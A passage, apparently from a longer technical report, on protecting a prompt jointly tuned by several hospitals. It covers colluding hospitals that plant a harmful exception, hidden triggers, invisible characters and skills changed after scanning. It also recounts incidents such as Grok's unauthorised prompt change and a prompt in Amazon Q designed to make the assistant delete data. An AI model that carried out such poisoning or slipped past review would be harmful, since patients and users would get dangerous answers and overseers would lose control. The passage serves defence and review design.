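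Suppose the merging model keeps every rule that any hospital submits. Hospital G submits an exception that stops the model from referring certain patients with chest pain to a doctor. The table shows how many of 20 questions about such patients the model gets wrong when only G submits the exception, and when F submits it too.

| Hospital left out | G acts alone | F and G collude |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
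| Any one of A to E | 20 | 20 |
| F | 20 | 20 |
| G | 0 | 20 |
| F and G together | 0 | 0 |

When F and G collude, each supplies the exception if the coordinator leaves out the other. All seven rebuilt prompts fail just as the original did, so the coordinator can't tell who is responsible. To expose them, the coordinator also has to leave out each of the 21 possible pairs, which brings the total to 28 rebuilt prompts. With f = 3, the coordinator also has to leave out each of the 35 groups of three, for a total of 63.

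Colluding hospitals can mask each other in an averaged vector too. Suppose positive values make the model refuse, five honest hospitals submit 1, and two malicious ones submit −6. The average is −1. Removing one malicious hospital raises it to about −0.17, which is still negative, and it returns to 1 only if both are removed.

Leaving hospitals out can also implicate an honest one. When two clauses are dangerous only together, as in the earlier example about telephone assessments, the danger disappears if the coordinator leaves out either of the hospitals that wrote them, although one may have acted in good faith. Leaving out the children's hospital will also change many answers, because its rules are useful. The comparison shows whose text affects the model's behaviour, but clinicians still have to judge whether the effect is harmful.

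A fault can also be spread over several lines. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted offensive replies on the social network X. According to the statement that Willison (2025) quotes, investigators experimentally removed instructions and identified three lines as the main causes. Two of these, about matching a post's tone and replying like a human, might have looked harmless to a reviewer.

The coordinator should repeat each rebuild several times, since a merging model may produce different prompts from the same submissions. The coordinator may also have to rerun earlier rounds, because the broadcast prompt could already contain the attacker's text. Rebuilding also conflicts with secure aggregation, because subtracting the sum for six hospitals from the sum for seven reveals the missing hospital's exact contribution.

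If none of the test questions contains the trigger, all the rebuilt prompts will seem to behave well. However, the coordinator can also compare the wording of written prompts.

### What reviewers can see

Comparing a prompt line by line with the last approved version shows exactly which rules have changed, so clinicians can concentrate on those. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) turned the prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude chatbot into a version history, then used it to make a similar comparison between the prompts for two successive models.

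The hospitals can also record who proposed each clause, when and why, and who approved it. If they later discover that one hospital was malicious, they can find every clause it proposed. A merging model that rewrites the whole page destroys this record. The coordinator could instead have the model propose separate edits to numbered clauses and name the submission each edit came from.

Soft prompts offer nothing comparable. Two versions may differ in all 20,000 numbers, and averaging mixes every hospital's contribution into each one.

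Reviewers can still miss a problem in readable text. Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, inserted instructions to leak private data into software installation guides. They asked 15 people at a European university to review three guides each and suggest improvements to clarity and completeness. No one identified the inserted instructions in any of the 45 reviews. In 40% of the reviews, people commented only on grammar or awkward phrasing.

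The participants were not looking for attacks, so trained reviewers with a clear brief would probably do better. The sample was also small. If each person had an 18% chance of noticing the instructions, all 15 would still miss them about 5% of the time. The result is a good reason for the hospitals to tell clinicians what harm to look for instead of just circulating the page for comments.

Reviewers may also be unable to see everything the model reads. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledged that invisible control characters could disguise commands in some attacks on Amazon's coding tools. The coordinator should therefore reject such characters before review, and clinicians should see exactly the text the model will receive.

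### What automated reviewers miss

The best evidence on automated review comes from agent skills, which are folders of instructions, sometimes with code, that AI agents load for particular tasks. People share skills on public sites, so installing one is like adopting a stranger's prompt. In February 2026, researchers uncovered a campaign that had spread hundreds of malicious skills through one such site, ClawHub.

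*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. The best overall, skill-vetter with the model Qwen3.6, missed 7.0% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of harmless ones. If it did equally well on the hospitals' pages, and the results were independent, it would catch both malicious hospitals in 86% of rounds and flag at least one of the five honest hospitals in 28%.

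These figures are probably too optimistic for the hospitals. Malicious skills typically steal data or run an attacker's commands, and this behaviour is easier to recognise as an attack than a subtly wrong medical exception. The results also depend heavily on the model used. With GPT-5.4, skill-vetter flagged 31% of harmless skills.

Some detectors recognised an attack and then wrongly dismissed it. This accounted for 151 of skill-vetter's 177 misses across the three models that Yang and colleagues tried. Another detector, skill-scanner, does not let its language model dismiss warnings from its fixed rules. With Qwen3.6, it missed 4.9% of malicious skills but flagged 17.8% of harmless ones. The hospitals could let a model add warnings but allow only a clinician to dismiss them, if clinicians have time to review the extra false alarms.

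Fixed rules alone are a poor defence against harm written in ordinary language. On a dataset of skills containing this kind of harm, two detectors caught only 7.5% and 11.8% of the malicious skills using rules alone. When they also used the language model Qwen3.6, they caught 96.8% and 64.5%. *SkillVetBench* (2026) found a similar gap on 19 skills that contained prompt injections. The malware scanner VirusTotal flagged none and ClawScan flagged three, while a language model flagged all 19. That model made no errors on the full test of 100 skills, but only 22 of them were harmless, so its actual false alarm rate could be as high as 13%.

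Too many warnings can be as unhelpful as too few. On ClawHub, one detector advised against installing 45.8% of the skills it checked, and reviewers who see that many warnings will probably start ignoring them. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) treats a match with a fixed rule only as a reason for further analysis, an approach that would also suit the hospitals.

An automated reviewer also needs enough context. A bug in Anthropic's coding tool passed several human and automated reviews. When the company later repeated the review with all the relevant code, its newer model found the bug and the older one did not. The hospitals should therefore give their reviewing model the whole prompt and the protected rules, and have it compare the changes with the original task, as APAgg does.

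### Two changes that bypassed approval

Review is useful only if nobody can release a prompt without it. Each of the following two incidents shows how one unauthorised change can reach every user, although neither involved joint tuning.

On 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt that governed Grok's replies on X. CNBC Africa reported that Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa even when users had asked about baseball salaries or cartoons. xAI said, in a statement quoted by IT-Online, that the change was unauthorised and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change bypassed the company's review process for prompt changes.

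xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, to prevent employees from changing them without review and to set up a monitoring team that works around the clock. The second measure matters most for the hospitals. A rule that staff must seek approval is much weaker than software that refuses to load an unapproved prompt.

A published prompt may not be the one in use. When xAI explained the July 2025 incident, Willison noticed that one of the prompt lines it blamed was missing from the published history. He attributed the gap to a manual publishing process and suggested updating the public copy automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

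The second incident involved the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the project's build system had an access token with excessive permissions. An attacker used it to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and the next release, version 1.84.0, automatically included that code. AWS describes it only as code, but SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) relays a report that it contained a prompt designed to make the assistant delete data. People had installed the extension more than 964,000 times in total.

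AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the malicious code from running. Customers were lucky, because the release process had not blocked the code. At the hospitals, permission to propose a change must therefore not include permission to release it, and a merged change should never go live automatically.

### Signing the exact text

The hospitals can enforce approval with digital signatures. The coordinator computes a hash of the finished artefact, and each approving hospital signs the hash with its own secret key. Changing one character changes the hash, so the signatures no longer match. This works equally well for soft prompts and steering vectors.

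The signed record should also include the model version, the settings, the test results, a version number and the hash of the previous record. The hash links the records into a history that nobody can alter unnoticed. The hospitals could require five signatures, the same threshold as for approving a clause when f = 2. An intruder who controlled the coordinator could then block a release but could not release their own prompt.

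Each hospital's software must check the signatures against the text it is about to give the model. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, describes a flaw called Plugin4Shell that affected four major coding agents. The agents requested a specific, reviewed version of a plug-in but never checked that the files they received matched it. Some systems don't request a specific version at all. Red Hat (2026) warns that people who reinstall a plug-in for Claude Code get whatever is in its repository at that moment.

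The signed text must also contain all of the shared prompt's rules, rather than link to any that someone could edit later. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes a June 2026 test of this risk by the security firm AIR. AIR published a harmless skill that told agents to read an outside web page, then changed the page after every scanner it tried had marked the skill as safe. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) points out that review and use happen at different moments, so anything that can change between them escapes review.

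Software should also load instructions only from an approved location. Many coding agents automatically follow a file called AGENTS.md in the folder where they are working. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that a security firm found such a file in a customer's downloads folder, with instructions to install a malicious package. The firm stopped the agent in time but could not find out how the file got there.

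Common formats for sharing instructions are starting to appear. Vaughan (2026), in *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain*, describes Agent Plugins 1.0, a specification that OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS and two other companies published on 6 August 2026. It sets out how to package skills so they work with different vendors' products. The specification could help hospitals that use different suppliers, but they would still have to decide who must approve a package and make sure their software checks the approvals.

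Each update needs its own approval, even if earlier versions have a good record. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who copied existing skills and added malicious code later.

### Releasing in stages

The hospitals can limit the harm from a mistake by using the new prompt with a few patients first. Suppose they answer 10,000 questions a week and the prompt causes a harmful answer to one in 1,000. A full release would cause about ten harmful answers in the first week, while a release to 5% of patients would cause one every two weeks on average. But the smaller release would take six weeks to reach 3,000 questions, and somebody would still have to notice the failure. Anthropic now plans gradual releases and waiting periods for changes that might reduce quality.

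An attacker with a secret trigger can wait until the release is complete to use it. Staged release therefore protects patients mainly from mistakes and from harm that doesn't need a trigger.

Monitoring has to continue after the full release. The hospitals could track how often the model refers patients with chest pain, by hospital and age group, and let clinicians report bad answers directly. Anthropic found early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, so a few specific measures may be more informative than overall satisfaction. The hospitals also need to act quickly. The faulty Grok update of July 2025 was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

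### Rolling back

Withdrawing a prompt should be easier than approving one. Any hospital should be able to stop using it for its own patients immediately. Withdrawing it everywhere could require three signatures when f = 2, so that two malicious hospitals could not remove a good prompt on their own.

The hospitals would normally return to the last approved version, but the harmful rule may have been added before it. The clause history shows when the rule first appeared, so they can go back to the version before that. This may remove useful rules added since, such as a warning about a contaminated medicine, and the hospitals should review those quickly and restore them.

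An old version still has valid signatures after the hospitals withdraw it, so an intruder could try to put it back into use. To prevent this, the hospitals need a signed list of withdrawn versions, which their software checks regularly. If the software cannot reach an up-to-date list, it could fall back on a standard reply that sends patients to a clinician. An attacker could then interrupt the service by blocking the connection, but could not keep a withdrawn prompt running that way.

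The Amazon incident shows why the list has to reach every copy. AWS replaced the stolen credentials, released version 1.85.0 and stopped distributing version 1.84.0, but the malicious code remained in existing installations. AWS had to ask customers to update those installations and any copies they had adapted, and it published the bad version's hash to help identify it.

A rollback also doesn't help patients who have already received bad advice. The hospitals should record which prompt version produced each answer so they can find those patients and call them.
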